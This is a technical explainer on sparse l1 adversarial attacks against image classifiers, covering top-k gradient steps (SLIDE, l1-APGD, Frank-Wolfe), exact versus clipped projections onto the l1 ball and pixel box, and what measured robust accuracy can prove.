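# Sparse l1 adversarial attacks: how top-k steps, projections and restarts work, and why they are hard to tune

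## What an l1 attack does and what its result can prove

An adversarial attack on an image classifier slightly alters an image so that the classifier mislabels it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives several reasons to run one. A security team may want to know what a hostile user could achieve, while a researcher may only want to know how badly a model behaves in the worst case, which random testing rarely uncovers. Either way, the result is usually the percentage of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack.

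That percentage depends on what counts as a slight alteration. An l1 attack limits the total size of the changes to the image, so the attacker can change a few colour values drastically or many slightly. Most published work on l1 attacks uses CIFAR-10, a benchmark of colour photographs in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, giving 3,072 coordinates, each scaled to between 0 and 1.

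### Norms, budgets and the allowed set

The perturbation δ is the list of changes that the attacker adds to the image x. For an image with four coordinates, δ might be (0.6, −0.3, 0.2, 0). Its l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, 1.1. Its l2 norm, or Euclidean length, is the square root of the sum of the squared values, √0.49 = 0.7. Its l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, 0.6. All three belong to the family ‖δ‖_p = (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), with l-infinity as the limit as p goes to infinity. A budget, written epsilon, is the maximum allowed value of one of these norms.

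*Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) uses an l1 budget of 12 for CIFAR-10 and gives 0.5 and 8/255 as the standard values for l2 and l-infinity. Because each budget uses a different norm, the largest number isn't necessarily the most generous budget. The table shows what each budget allows for an image of 3,072 coordinates.

| Budget | Largest possible change to one coordinate | Change per coordinate if spread evenly | l1 norm when spread evenly |
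|---|---|---|---|
| l1 = 12 | 1 | 0.004 | 12 |
| l2 = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.009 | 27.7 |
| l-infinity = 8/255 | 0.031 | 0.031 | 96.4 |

The sets of perturbations allowed by the l1 and l-infinity budgets each include perturbations that the other excludes. Changing every coordinate by the full l-infinity budget produces a perturbation with eight times the l1 norm that the l1 budget permits. Turning a single pixel from black to white uses only 3 units of l1 norm, a quarter of the l1 budget, but its l-infinity norm is about 32 times the l-infinity budget. The l-infinity budget limits each coordinate separately, whereas the l1 budget limits the total change, so an l1 attacker can use the whole budget on twelve coordinates and leave the other 3,060 untouched.

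Robustness to one kind of change is therefore weak evidence of robustness to the other. Croce and Hein attacked a classifier trained to resist l-infinity perturbations. It correctly labelled 88.7% of unaltered test images, but only 4.9% under an attack with an l1 budget of 12. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that the two kinds of robustness unavoidably conflict in a simple artificial task. One feature in that task agrees strongly with the label, and d other features each carry a weak signal of the label, of size η, which shrinks as 1/√d. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands l-infinity perturbations smaller than 1, but an l1 perturbation of size 1 can defeat it. A classifier that sums the weak features withstands l1 perturbations up to the order of √d, but fails when an l-infinity attacker shifts every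 feature by 2η. With an l-infinity budget of 2η and an l1 budget of 2, no classifier can have an average error over the two attacks below one half, the error rate of a constant guess. Tramèr and Boneh note that real data are far more complicated than this.

The l1 budget, epsilon, also varies between papers. Tramèr and Boneh used 2000/255, about 7.8, on CIFAR-10, while some later work uses 4 or less. Two l1 results are therefore comparable only at the same epsilon.

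The budget is only half of the constraint, because the altered image must still be an image. A coordinate at 0.4 can rise by at most 0.6 or fall by at most 0.4, whatever the budget says. The l1 ball of radius 12 (all points within l1 distance 12 of x) contains points at which one coordinate has moved by 12, and no image corresponds to them. The allowed set is the part of the ball that lies inside the box of valid images, and the attacker's problem is to

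maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

Here f is the classifier, y the correct label and L a loss such as cross-entropy, which grows as the classifier's probability for the correct label falls. The attacker wants a wrong label, but the predicted label changes abruptly and gives no useful gradient, so the attack uses the loss instead. Croce and Hein point out that the box matters most for l1, because the l1 budget is much larger than the other two and the l1 ball extends far outside the box.

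### Sparse in practice, though not by definition

People often call l1 attacks sparse attacks. Strictly, a perturbation is sparse when few of its coordinates are nonzero, and the number of nonzero coordinates is called l0. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, prefer a looser sense in which only a few coordinates change significantly and tiny changes elsewhere do not matter. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) uses the fact that no coordinate can change by more than 1, so a perturbation of twelve coordinates has an l1 norm of at most 12. A classifier that resists every perturbation with an l1 norm of up to 12 therefore also resists any change to twelve coordinates.

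The reverse does not hold, because an l1 budget does not require the attacker to concentrate the changes. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) kept the l1 budget, capped the change to any one coordinate, and reran three l1 attacks at successively tighter caps. In all 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained classifier, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the uncapped success rate. At those caps, the median attack kept 97% of its success, while its largest single change fell by about 80%.

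They also tracked effective support, ‖δ‖₁²/‖δ‖₂², which estimates how many coordinates the perturbation is spread across and is about 2.5 for the four-coordinate example above. Effective support nearly tripled, but the perturbations stayed far from uniform. In one CIFAR-10 comparison at equal l1 norm, the median rose from 37 coordinates to 90, out of 3,072. The budgets in these tests were small (4 on CIFAR-10 and 20 on ImageNet, a benchmark of larger photographs). Classifiers trained to resist attacks behaved less regularly. Against two such models, both trained on l-infinity perturbations, one of the attacks lost more than 5% of its success at every cap.

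### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to search the allowed set is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The name comes from minimisation, though an attacker climbs. Each iteration makes two moves: a step that should raise the loss, then a projection that returns the result to the allowed set. The l-infinity version is the familiar one, and Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, write its update as

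δ ← P(δ + α · sign(g)),

where g is the gradient of the loss at the current image, α the step size and P the projection. The gradient holds one number per coordinate, the rate at which the loss rises as that coordinate increases. The sign function discards the magnitudes, so every coordinate with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, up or down.

Suppose a coordinate starts at 0.400, the budget is 8/255 (0.031) and the step size α is 2/255 (0.008). If the gradient stays positive, four steps bring the coordinate to 0.431, the maximum the budget allows. A fifth step takes it to 0.439, and the projection returns it to 0.431. Projection under l-infinity is just this clipping, applied to each coordinate separately, with a second clip to keep values between 0 and 1.

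The sign step is also the steepest ascent step for l-infinity. Over a short distance the loss changes by roughly Σ g_i δ_i. Each coordinate has its own limit, so this sum is largest when every coordinate moves to its limit in the direction of its gradient.

L-infinity PGD works well with little tuning. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Against an undefended ImageNet classifier, Doldo and colleagues needed a median of three iterations per image at a budget of 4/255, although some images on defended models took thousands. Mądry and colleagues conjectured from their results that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. Their experiments on this point covered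 only l-infinity balls, and the l1 case has turned out to be harder.

PGD needs white-box access, which means the attacker knows the whole model, including its parameters, and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can typically only submit images and see the scores or labels the model returns.

### What success and failure establish

Anyone can quickly check a successful attack by adding up the sizes of the changes to confirm that the total is within the limit, confirming that every coordinate lies between 0 and 1, and running the classifier on the altered image. A wrong label then proves that the allowed set contains an error, however crude the search was. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes that a failed attack cannot guarantee that the set is free of adversarial examples, because a stronger attack might find them.

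True robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at every point of the allowed set. Doldo and colleagues note that verifying this is computationally intractable in general. In practice, people measure the share of images that the classifier labels correctly at every point one attack tested. This figure is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because the attack tests only some points of the allowed set and can miss errors at the others.

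Croce and Hein's results for a single CIFAR-10 classifier, which they had trained against l1 perturbations, show how loose the bound can be. The classifier labelled 87.1% of 1,000 unaltered test images correctly. At a budget of 12, its robust accuracy was 86.3% under one black-box attack and 71.8% under another. Two PGD attacks with 100 iterations each gave 66.6% and 61.3%. Pooling the successes of five attacks, with more computation, gave 59.7%. These five robust accuracies are all valid upper bounds, but the lowest is the most informative, and the true value may be lower still. Testing on 1,000 images also leaves a sampling error of about three percentage points either way, which a better attack would not remove.

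Shirian and colleagues ran an l1 attack on an ImageNet classifier with and without a cap. Of the images that the classifier initially labelled correctly, the attack broke 63.5% without a cap and 78.75% with a cap of 32/255. Every perturbation that respects the cap is also allowed without it, so the uncapped run must have missed adversarial examples for at least 15% of those images. The tighter constraint happened to make the search easier. The uncapped result alone would have given no sign of a problem.

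Carlini and colleagues warn that attacks very often fail because someone made a correctable error in applying them, which is the main reason to distrust a high robust accuracy. They also acknowledge that norm budgets match real threats poorly. They think a model that resists small l_p perturbations may still fail against realistic attackers, but a model that cannot resist those perturbations will almost certainly fail.

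A certificate proves that no perturbation within a given radius changes the label, so the share of images that are both correctly classified and certified is a lower bound on robust accuracy. For l1 on CIFAR-10, *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certified accuracy at radii from 0.25 to 2.25, far below the radius of 12 at which Croce and Hein ran their attacks.

### The choices left to the attacker

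Croce and Hein observe that PGD has a settled form for l-infinity and l2 but not for l1. Because l1 limits the total change across all coordinates, the steepest ascent step changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient magnitude. An attack of 100 iterations could then change at most 100 of the 3,072 coordinates. Practical attacks such as SLIDE therefore change the k coordinates with the largest gradient magnitudes at each step, and the user has to choose k.

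The effect of the step size depends on k. A step of total length η divided equally over k coordinates moves each by η/k, so doubling k halves each change unless the attacker also doubles η. Projection is harder than clipping because pulling one coordinate back frees budget that another could use. The attacker must also decide whether to compute the nearest point of the allowed set exactly or approximate it.

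The remaining choices determine how much computation the attack uses. Each iteration requires one forward and one backward pass through the network. A run can start from the original image or from a random point nearby, and restarting from new random points gives the attack more chances to break images that have survived so far. For their CIFAR-10 evaluation, Tramèr and Boneh allowed 100 steps and 20 restarts, or up to 2,000 gradient computations per image. A poor setting for any of these choices leaves more images unbroken, which raises the measured robust accuracy just as a better classifier would.

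## Choosing which coordinates to change at each step

At each iteration, an l1 attacker has a gradient entry for each of the 3,072 coordinates, but moving one coordinate further leaves less of the budget for the others, so the attacker must choose which coordinates to change in that step.

### Steepest ascent under each norm

The steepest ascent step is the step v of norm at most α that most increases the linearised loss, Σ g_i v_i. Maini, Wong and Kolter explain in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* that attackers prefer it to a step proportional to the gradient because the gradient at an unaltered image is typically too small for efficient progress. A steepest ascent step has length α however small the gradient is.

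For l-infinity, this is the familiar sign step, v = α · sign(g), and the gain is α Σ|g_i|.

For l2, the Euclidean length of v is at most α. Among all vectors of equal length, the one in the direction of g has the largest dot product with g, so the step is v = α · g/‖g‖₂ and the gain is α‖g‖₂. Every coordinate moves in proportion to its gradient.

For l1, let M be the largest gradient magnitude. Then

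Σ g_i v_i ≤ Σ |g_i||v_i| ≤ M Σ |v_i| ≤ αM.

Changing only the coordinate whose gradient has magnitude M, by the full α, achieves this maximum. Using part of α on a coordinate with a smaller gradient magnitude gains less per unit, so the steepest l1 step changes a single coordinate unless two tie for the largest magnitude. The table shows all three steps for the gradient (5, −4, 3, 1) and α = 1.

| Norm | Steepest ascent step | Linearised gain |
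|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (1, −1, 1, 1) | 13 |
| l2 | (0.70, −0.56, 0.42, 0.14) | 7.1 |
| l1 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 5 |

The gains differ mainly because a step of length 1 allows far more movement under l-infinity than under l1. The more important difference is that the l1 step leaves the second coordinate unchanged, even though its gradient is nearly as large as that of the first.

Plain l1 PGD repeats this step, so each iteration computes 3,072 derivatives but changes only one coordinate. A hundred iterations can change at most a hundred coordinates, which is more than enough to use up a budget of 12. But the attack has to find them one at a time, from gradients that shift after every move, and few iterations are left to replace bad choices.

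An attack that changes only the coordinate with the largest gradient at each step can get stuck. Suppose that coordinate has already reached its maximum value of 1 and its gradient still points upwards. The step pushes it past 1, and clipping puts it back. The image has not changed, so the gradient has not changed either, and the next iteration selects the same coordinate again. Maini and colleagues avoid this loop by choosing only from coordinates that can still move in the step's direction without leaving the allowed range.

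### SLIDE, step by step

Tramèr and Boneh designed SLIDE to move many coordinates at once. The user supplies the image x, the number of iterations, a step size γ, a percentile q and the l1 budget ε. The perturbation r starts at zero, and each iteration runs as follows:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss at x + r.
2. Find the q-th percentile of the gradient magnitudes |g_i|.
3. Build a vector e that holds the sign of g_i wherever |g_i| reaches that percentile, and 0 everywhere else.
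4. Divide e by its l1 norm. Every nonzero entry is 1 or −1, so this norm is simply k, the number of selected coordinates.
5. Add γ times the result to r. Each selected coordinate moves by γ/k, and the whole step has an l1 norm of γ.
6. Project r onto the l1 ball of radius ε.

On CIFAR-10, a percentile of 99% selects about 31 coordinates. With γ = 1, each of them moves by about 0.03.

A higher percentile q means a smaller k. Tramèr and Boneh's pseudocode is clear on this, although their explanatory text suggests the reverse by associating large values of q with updates to many coordinates. Croce and Hein describe the same setting as a sparsity of 0.01 in one place and as k = 31 in another. Settings from different papers therefore need to be converted to coordinate counts before they are compared.

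SLIDE ignores gradient entries for coordinates that are already at 0 or 1 and whose gradient points out of the box. This rule appears in the text but not in the pseudocode, so someone who implements the pseudocode alone will miss it. Each of these coordinates would then keep using up its share of the step, γ/k, without moving, and the effective step would shrink as more coordinates reached the edge.

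By the linear estimate, a top-k step gains γ times the average of the k largest gradient magnitudes, so spreading the step over more coordinates never increases the gain. With the gradient (5, −4, 3, 1) and γ = 1, the gain falls from 5 for one coordinate to 4.5 for two. But the linear estimate holds only for small movements, and a single-coordinate step moves its coordinate k times as far as a top-k step moves each of its coordinates. The estimate also leaves out the box constraint and the limited number of iterations.

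Tramèr and Boneh tested whether spreading helps in practice by running SLIDE with several values of q, alongside single-coordinate PGD, for up to 1,000 steps. They used undefended models for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and tracked the cross-entropy loss. At suitable values of q, SLIDE reached a far higher loss than single-coordinate PGD. But undefended models are easy to attack. In the paper's main evaluation, SLIDE reduced the undefended CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 0.2%. A higher loss on an undefended model therefore does not by itself show that the attack would succeed on more images against a robust model.

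Their comparison of SLIDE with EAD, a slower attack that treats the search as a full optimisation problem, is more informative about defended models. Across five CIFAR-10 models, four of them adversarially trained, accuracies under the two attacks differed by at most 1.8 percentage points. The model they trained against l1 perturbations had 66.6% accuracy under both. SLIDE was attractive for training because it could match a slower attack, but agreement between two attacks does not show that either gives an accuracy close to the true robust accuracy.

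### A sparse step does not mean a sparse perturbation

The k in a top-k step is the number of coordinates that one iteration changes, and the final perturbation can change more than k. The gradient shifts as the image changes, so successive iterations may select different coordinates. With k = 31, 100 iterations make 3,100 selections, enough to change every coordinate of a CIFAR-10 image. When a coordinate returns to its original value, it is usually because of the projection, which can remove small changes when the perturbation exceeds the budget.

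Lowering k therefore does not set a hard limit on the number of changed coordinates. An attacker who needs such a limit must impose an l0 constraint, as *Sparse-PGD* (2024) recommends.

### Drawing k at random

With a fixed k, every step changes the same number of coordinates by the same amount. Maini and colleagues instead draw k at random from a range at each step and move each selected coordinate by α/k. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 12, they used α = 1 and k from 5 to 20, so each selected coordinate moves by 0.05 to 0.2. On MNIST, with a budget of 10, they used α = 0.8 and the same range of k.

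Maini and colleagues varied k to counter gradient masking, in which a model has adversarial examples but its gradients are useless for finding them. Tramèr and Boneh had found this problem in MNIST models that they trained on several kinds of perturbation. Maini and colleagues report that varying k helped to reduce it in their experiments, but they do not derive the effect from theory. The remedy was at best partial, because a CIFAR-10 model that they trained on this l1 attack alone resisted it but still failed against other l1 attacks.

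Tramèr and Boneh also randomised their setting, q, for a related reason. When they kept q constant during adversarial training, the model overfitted and did not become robust in general, so they drew q at random between 80% and 99.5% for each attack. On CIFAR-10, this means a k between about 15 and 610, which barely overlaps with the 5 to 20 that Maini and colleagues chose. Both groups had a practical reason to vary k, but neither had a principle for choosing its value.

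### The steepest step inside the box

Croce and Hein found part of such a principle by deriving the steepest step again with the box included. The single-coordinate result assumes that one coordinate can absorb the whole step. In an image it often cannot, because the edge of the box is too close. The corrected problem is to

maximise Σ g_i δ_i over δ, subject to ‖δ‖₁ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x_i + δ_i ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

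Each coordinate should move in the direction of its gradient g_i or stay where it is. Its room, z_i, is the distance from x_i to the edge of the box in that direction, which is 1 − x_i if g_i is positive and x_i if g_i is negative. If coordinate i moves a distance a_i, the task is to maximize Σ |g_i| a_i with each a_i between 0 and z_i and Σ a_i at most ε.

The best solution fills the coordinates in order of gradient magnitude. The coordinate with the largest magnitude moves all the way to the edge, then the next largest, and so on until the budget runs out, which may leave the last coordinate partway. No other allocation does better. If a coordinate with a larger gradient still had room while one with a smaller gradient was using budget, transferring some of that budget would raise the sum. (Croce and Hein's formal statement prints the ordering the wrong way round, but their proof sorts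 the magnitudes in decreasing order.)

With the same gradient (5, −4, 3, 1), the image (0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5) and a budget of 1, the coordinates have room to move by 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.5. Moving the first three as far as they can go uses the whole budget, 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1, so the step is (0.1, −0.3, 0.6, 0) and the gain is 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.8 = 3.5. The table compares this step with top-k steps of length 1 after clipping to the box.

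| Step | Change after clipping | Budget used | Gain without the box | Gain after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 1 | (0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.10 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | (0.1, −0.3, 0, 0) | 0.40 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Top-k, k = 3 | (0.1, −0.3, 0.33, 0) | 0.73 | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | (0.1, −0.25, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.85 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| Box-aware | (0.1, −0.3, 0.6, 0) | 1.00 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

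The single-coordinate step is the best without the box constraint but the worst of the five after clipping, which removes nine tenths of its length. Moving three coordinates recovers most of what was lost, but dividing the step equally still gives the first coordinate more than the box allows and the third too little. SLIDE's rule of ignoring coordinates at the edge does not help here, because none of the four is at the edge when the step begins. If the gradient stayed constant, single-coordinate PGD with that rule and an exact projection would take three iterations to reach the box-aware result.

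How many coordinates the box-aware step moves depends on the image and the gradient. Croce and Hein calculated the average. With the coordinates in order of gradient magnitude, the step needs more than m of them exactly when the room of the first m adds up to less than ε. The mean of a positive whole number is the sum, over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that it exceeds m. The expected count is therefore

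Σ P(z_1 + … + z_m < ε), summed from m = 0 to d − 1.

To evaluate these probabilities, Croce and Hein assumed that the coordinates of the image are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and that no gradient entry is zero. The room of each coordinate is then also uniform, whichever way its gradient points. At a budget of 12, the expected count is about 24.7. The average room is 0.5, so 24 coordinates have room for 12 units on average. The expected count is slightly higher because the last coordinate usually has more room than the remaining budget can fill. Croce and Hein also proved a simpler lower bound of (⌊3ε⌋ + 1)/2, where ⌊3ε⌋ is 3ε rounded down, which gives 18.5 at a budget of 12.

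Real photographs do not satisfy the uniform assumption, since neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values. The count can also be far from 24.7. If every coordinate of an image were exactly 0 or 1, each coordinate able to move could move by 1, and the step would change 12 coordinates. In a dark image whose largest gradients all point towards black, the step would need to change many more, because each coordinate has little room to fall. Croce and Hein conclude that a fixed k is suboptimal, because the right number varies from image to image.

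Their result partly supports SLIDE, whose 31 coordinates are close to the expected count. But Croce and Hein did not use the box-aware step in their own attack, l1-APGD, because they considered it too slow for the usual iteration limits. It would change only about 2ε coordinates per iteration, less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 image. The calculation finds the best single step for a linearised loss, but an attack needs a good sequence of steps on a curved loss. Their attack therefore keeps SLIDE's equal division and starts with a much larger k, which it adjusts during the run. However, *Sparse-PGD* cites later work that found slow convergence in both SLIDE and l1-APGD.

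### Frank-Wolfe attacks

At each iteration, a Frank-Wolfe attack finds the point of the allowed set where the linearised loss is highest, then moves part of the way towards it. Any point between two allowed images is also allowed, so the attack never leaves the set and needs no projection. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) chose this method for l1 in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* because they considered projection onto the part of the l1 ball inside the box too complicated.

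To find the target point, their attack sorts the coordinates by gradient magnitude and moves them to the edge of the box, largest gradient first, until it has used the whole l1 budget. Croce and Hein derived this rule two years later as the steepest step. Kang and colleagues had already accounted for the box, but they did not analyse how many coordinates the rule would move. They ran the attack on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with l1 budgets from 37.5 to 2,400 on the 0-to-1 scale, taking 10 steps during adversarial training and 50 during evaluation.

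The weak point may be how far the attack moves towards each target. At iteration t, it moves 1/t of the way:

x_t = (1 − 1/t) x_{t−1} + (1/t) · target_t.

The first iteration moves the image all the way to its target, the second moves it half of the way, and the fiftieth moves it only 2% of the distance. The final image is therefore the plain average of all the targets. The first target, which the attack computed before it had explored anything, counts as much as the last.

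Tramèr and Boneh included this attack in their comparison of up to 1,000 steps, and SLIDE with a suitable q far outperformed it too. They believed the shrinking steps were the cause. Shrinking steps suit convex problems, where every local optimum is also a global one. A neural network's loss is not convex, and they argued that large early moves followed by small ones make the attack more likely to end at a poor local optimum. The averaging formula makes this explanation plausible, but the comparison did not isolate the step schedule from the other differences between the attacks.

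*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019) used the same Frank-Wolfe attack for l1 and reports that its results changed only slightly when the attacks ran for 50 steps instead of 200. This is weak evidence that the attack is strong, since an attack stuck at a poor local optimum would give equally stable results.

A more recent comparison seems to reverse the ranking. In *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier that was 94.37% accurate on unaltered test images. After ten iterations at their largest l1 budget, Frank-Wolfe had reduced accuracy to 92.08% and PGD only to 94.19%.

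Much of the difference comes from the budget, which was 64/255, or about 0.25, roughly one forty-eighth of the 12 that Croce and Hein used. At 0.25, most coordinates have room to change by the entire budget, and Croce and Hein's formula gives an expected count of only 1.3. Concentrating the change on very few coordinates is therefore close to ideal for a linearised loss. Frank-Wolfe changed an average of 2.8 coordinates in these runs, whereas the PGD baseline changed about 2,957, by less than 0.0001 each on average. Because that baseline spread its changes over almost the whole image, it was neither single-coordinate PGD nor a top-k attack. The comparison also omitted SLIDE and l1-APGD, so it does not contradict Tramèr and Boneh's result.

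Korotkova and Katrutsa also tested two refinements. One averages gradients across iterations (momentum), and the other can reduce the weight of an earlier target that turned out badly (away steps). Away steps are directly relevant to Tramèr and Boneh's complaint because they let the attack undo its early moves. Neither refinement helped. After ten iterations, the classifier's accuracy was 92.13% with momentum and 92.10% with away steps. But the budget was so small and the iterations so few that an early mistake had little chance to affect the result. The explanation still needs to be tested at the budgets people normally use for l1 attacks.

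## Returning the perturbation to the allowed set

Once an attack has used most of its l1 budget, a top-k step usually takes the perturbation outside the allowed set, and the projection brings it back. PGD projects after every step, so a flaw in the projection affects the whole run. Because all coordinates share the budget, the projection also determines how much of the change to each coordinate remains.

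### Projection onto the l1 ball

The calculation is easier to follow without the box at first. Let v be the proposed change from the original image, including everything that earlier steps added. Its projection is the change w that minimises Σ(w_i − v_i)² subject to Σ|w_i| ≤ ε. If v is already within the budget, w is simply v. If it is not, the solution, which Duchi, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues (2008), in *Efficient Projections onto the ℓ1-Ball for Learning in High Dimensions*, derive from the optimality conditions, is

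w_i = sign(v_i) · max(|v_i| − θ, 0).

This operation, called soft thresholding, subtracts the same threshold θ from every magnitude and sets a coordinate's change to zero if the result would be negative.

The projection shortens every surviving coordinate by the same threshold θ because unequal cuts would move the point farther than necessary. Suppose it shortened one surviving coordinate by 0.3 and another by 0.1. Together they would contribute 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10 to the squared distance. Shortening both by 0.2 would leave the l1 norm unchanged and reduce the contribution to 0.08. A coordinate whose magnitude is below θ cannot be shortened by that much, so the projection sets it to zero.

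The remaining task is to find θ. If the m largest magnitudes survive, what is left of them must add up to ε, so

θ = (sum of the m largest magnitudes − ε) / m.

To find m, Duchi and colleagues sort the magnitudes in decreasing order and take the largest m for which the m-th magnitude exceeds the θ computed from the first m. Take v = (1.0, 0.6, 0.2) and a budget of 0.6. For m = 1, θ is 0.4, which is below 1.0. For m = 2, θ is (1.6 − 0.6)/2 = 0.5, which is below 0.6. For m = 3, θ is (1.8 − 0.6)/3 = 0.4, which is above 0.2, so the third coordinate is set to zero. Hence m = 2, θ = 0.5 and w = (0.5, 0.1, 0).

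Sorting d numbers takes time proportional to d log d, or O(d log d). Duchi and colleagues also give a method that avoids the full sort. It splits the magnitudes around a randomly chosen one, finds which side θ lies on, and repeats on that side. They give its expected running time as O(d), but many equal magnitudes can slow it down, and a sparse perturbation has many because most of its entries are zero.

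Soft thresholding itself produces sparsity because it shrinks every coordinate by the same amount, stopping at zero, and so removes a larger fraction of small changes. In the example, it removes half of the first change, five sixths of the second and all of the third. Projection onto an l2 ball multiplies every coordinate by the same factor, so it never reduces a nonzero change to zero.

Over a run, the projection shrinks every changed coordinate a little at each iteration. Suppose a perturbation spreads the full budget of 12 over 200 coordinates, and a top-k step of length 1 then moves 31 new ones by about 0.032 each. The total is now 13, over 231 coordinates. If every change is larger than the threshold θ, then θ is 1/231, or about 0.004. A coordinate that the attack selects only once loses about that much per iteration, so it returns to its original value after seven or eight iterations.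 The final perturbation therefore consists mainly of coordinates that the attack selected repeatedly or moved a long way.

### The clipping shortcut

The l1 projection does not enforce the box constraint, so it can return values below 0 or above 1. SLIDE and the l1 attack of Maini and colleagues clip each coordinate to the box afterwards, which always gives an allowed image. Each coordinate's original value lies inside the box, so clipping can only move the coordinate towards that value and cannot increase the l1 norm of the perturbation.

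But clipping can lower the norm, which leaves part of the budget unused. Suppose the image in the example is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5). The l1 projection returned the change (0.5, 0.1, 0), which would raise the first coordinate to 1.4. Clipping cuts that coordinate's change to 0.1 and leaves (0.1, 0.1, 0), which uses only 0.2 of the 0.6 budget. The second and third coordinates had room for the other 0.4, but the threshold had already reduced their changes to fit the first coordinate's change within the budget.

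Croce and Hein proved that this happens under broad conditions. The shortcut's result never has a larger l1 norm than the exact projection onto the allowed set. The two results are the same if v is already within the budget or if its l1 projection lies inside the box. Otherwise, the shortcut's norm is strictly smaller if the exact projection uses the full budget or if v changes at least one coordinate to a value inside the box.

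The shortcut repeatedly pulls the search back towards the original image during a run with a limited number of steps. They describe the shortcut as hiding part of the allowed set from the attack, which is a little too strong if taken literally. It leaves an image that is already allowed unchanged, so every allowed image can still be reached in principle, and a later step can use the budget that an earlier projection wasted.

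### The exact projection onto ball and box

The exact projection also takes account of z_i, each coordinate's room before the edge of the box, measured here from the original value in the direction of the proposed change. The solution that Croce and Hein derive is

w_i = sign(v_i) · max(0, min(|v_i| − λ, z_i)).

The projection subtracts a common threshold λ from each magnitude, as before, but stops any coordinate that would still overshoot the box at the box's edge. If clipping to the box is enough to bring the perturbation within the budget, λ is zero. Otherwise, λ is the value at which the magnitudes of w sum to ε. Unlike the shortcut, this calculation of λ counts only the movement that each coordinate can make within the box.

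In the example, the three coordinates have room for changes of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.5. With λ = 0, the changes are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, which add up to 0.8 and exceed the budget of 0.6. As λ rises from 0 to 0.1, only the third change shrinks, because the first two are still clipped at the edge of the box. At λ = 0.1, the total is 0.7. From there the second and third shrink together until the total reaches 0.6 at λ = 0.15, which gives the exact projection, (0.1, 0.45, 0.05).

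Reversing the shortcut's steps, so that clipping comes before the l1 projection, also uses the whole budget here. But it needlessly reduces the change to the first coordinate, so the result is not the nearest allowed point.

| Method | Resulting change | Budget used | Euclidean distance from v |
|---|---|---|---|
| l1 projection, then clipping | (0.1, 0.1, 0) | 0.2 | 1.05 |
| Clipping, then l1 projection | (0.03, 0.43, 0.13) | 0.6 | 0.98 |
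| Exact projection | (0.1, 0.45, 0.05) | 0.6 | 0.92 |

The exact projection takes little more computation than ordinary l1 projection. As λ grows, the total changes at a constant rate between breakpoints. Each coordinate has one breakpoint at |v_i| − z_i, where it leaves the edge of the box, and another at |v_i|, where it reaches zero. Croce and Hein sort these 2d values and step through them until the total falls to ε, which again takes O(d log d) time. (Their proof uses increasing order, which a search starting at λ = 0 needs, but the printed pseudocode uses decreasing order.) Their timings suggest that the extra computation hardly matters in practice. For 100 iterations on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, SLIDE took about 25 seconds and l1-APGD, which uses the exact projection, took 27. The two-second gap also reflects the other differences between the attacks.

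Bisection is a simpler alternative. The total never rises as λ grows, so one can start with an interval that contains the required λ and keep halving it. Shirian and colleagues halve the interval 32 times per projection. They also describe three checks that would catch most implementation mistakes: on random inputs, the result must satisfy every constraint, an allowed perturbation must come back unchanged, and the output must agree with an independent implementation.

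### What the shortcut costs an attack

Croce and Hein simulated single steps on random images to measure how much of the budget the shortcut leaves unused. They picked a random point in the allowed set, added a top-k step whose l1 norm equaled the entire budget, and projected the result with both the exact projection and the shortcut. For k below about 50, the exact projection stayed on the surface of the l1 ball, while the shortcut ended far inside it. With a budget of 12, such a step moves each selected coordinate by 0.39 when k = 31, which often takes it outside the box, but by only 0.02 when k = 600, which rarely does.

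SLIDE normally uses k = 31 on CIFAR-10, well within the range where the shortcut did badly, but the simulation probably exaggerates the harm to SLIDE. Croce and Hein ran SLIDE at a budget of 12 with a step size of 3.06, about a quarter of the simulated length, so each coordinate moved by only 0.1 per step. These shorter steps overshoot the box less often and by less.

Their tests on trained classifiers agree with this. They ran SLIDE, the attack of Maini and colleagues and two versions of l1-APGD for 100 iterations with each projection, on two CIFAR-10 classifiers, one trained against l1 perturbations and the other against l2. In almost every case, the exact projection gave a higher loss and a lower robust accuracy. It helped l1-APGD a great deal but the two older attacks only slightly, and the difference was larger on the l2-trained classifier. Replacing the projection is therefore an easy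 way to improve SLIDE, but even with the exact projection, SLIDE still did clearly worse than l1-APGD.

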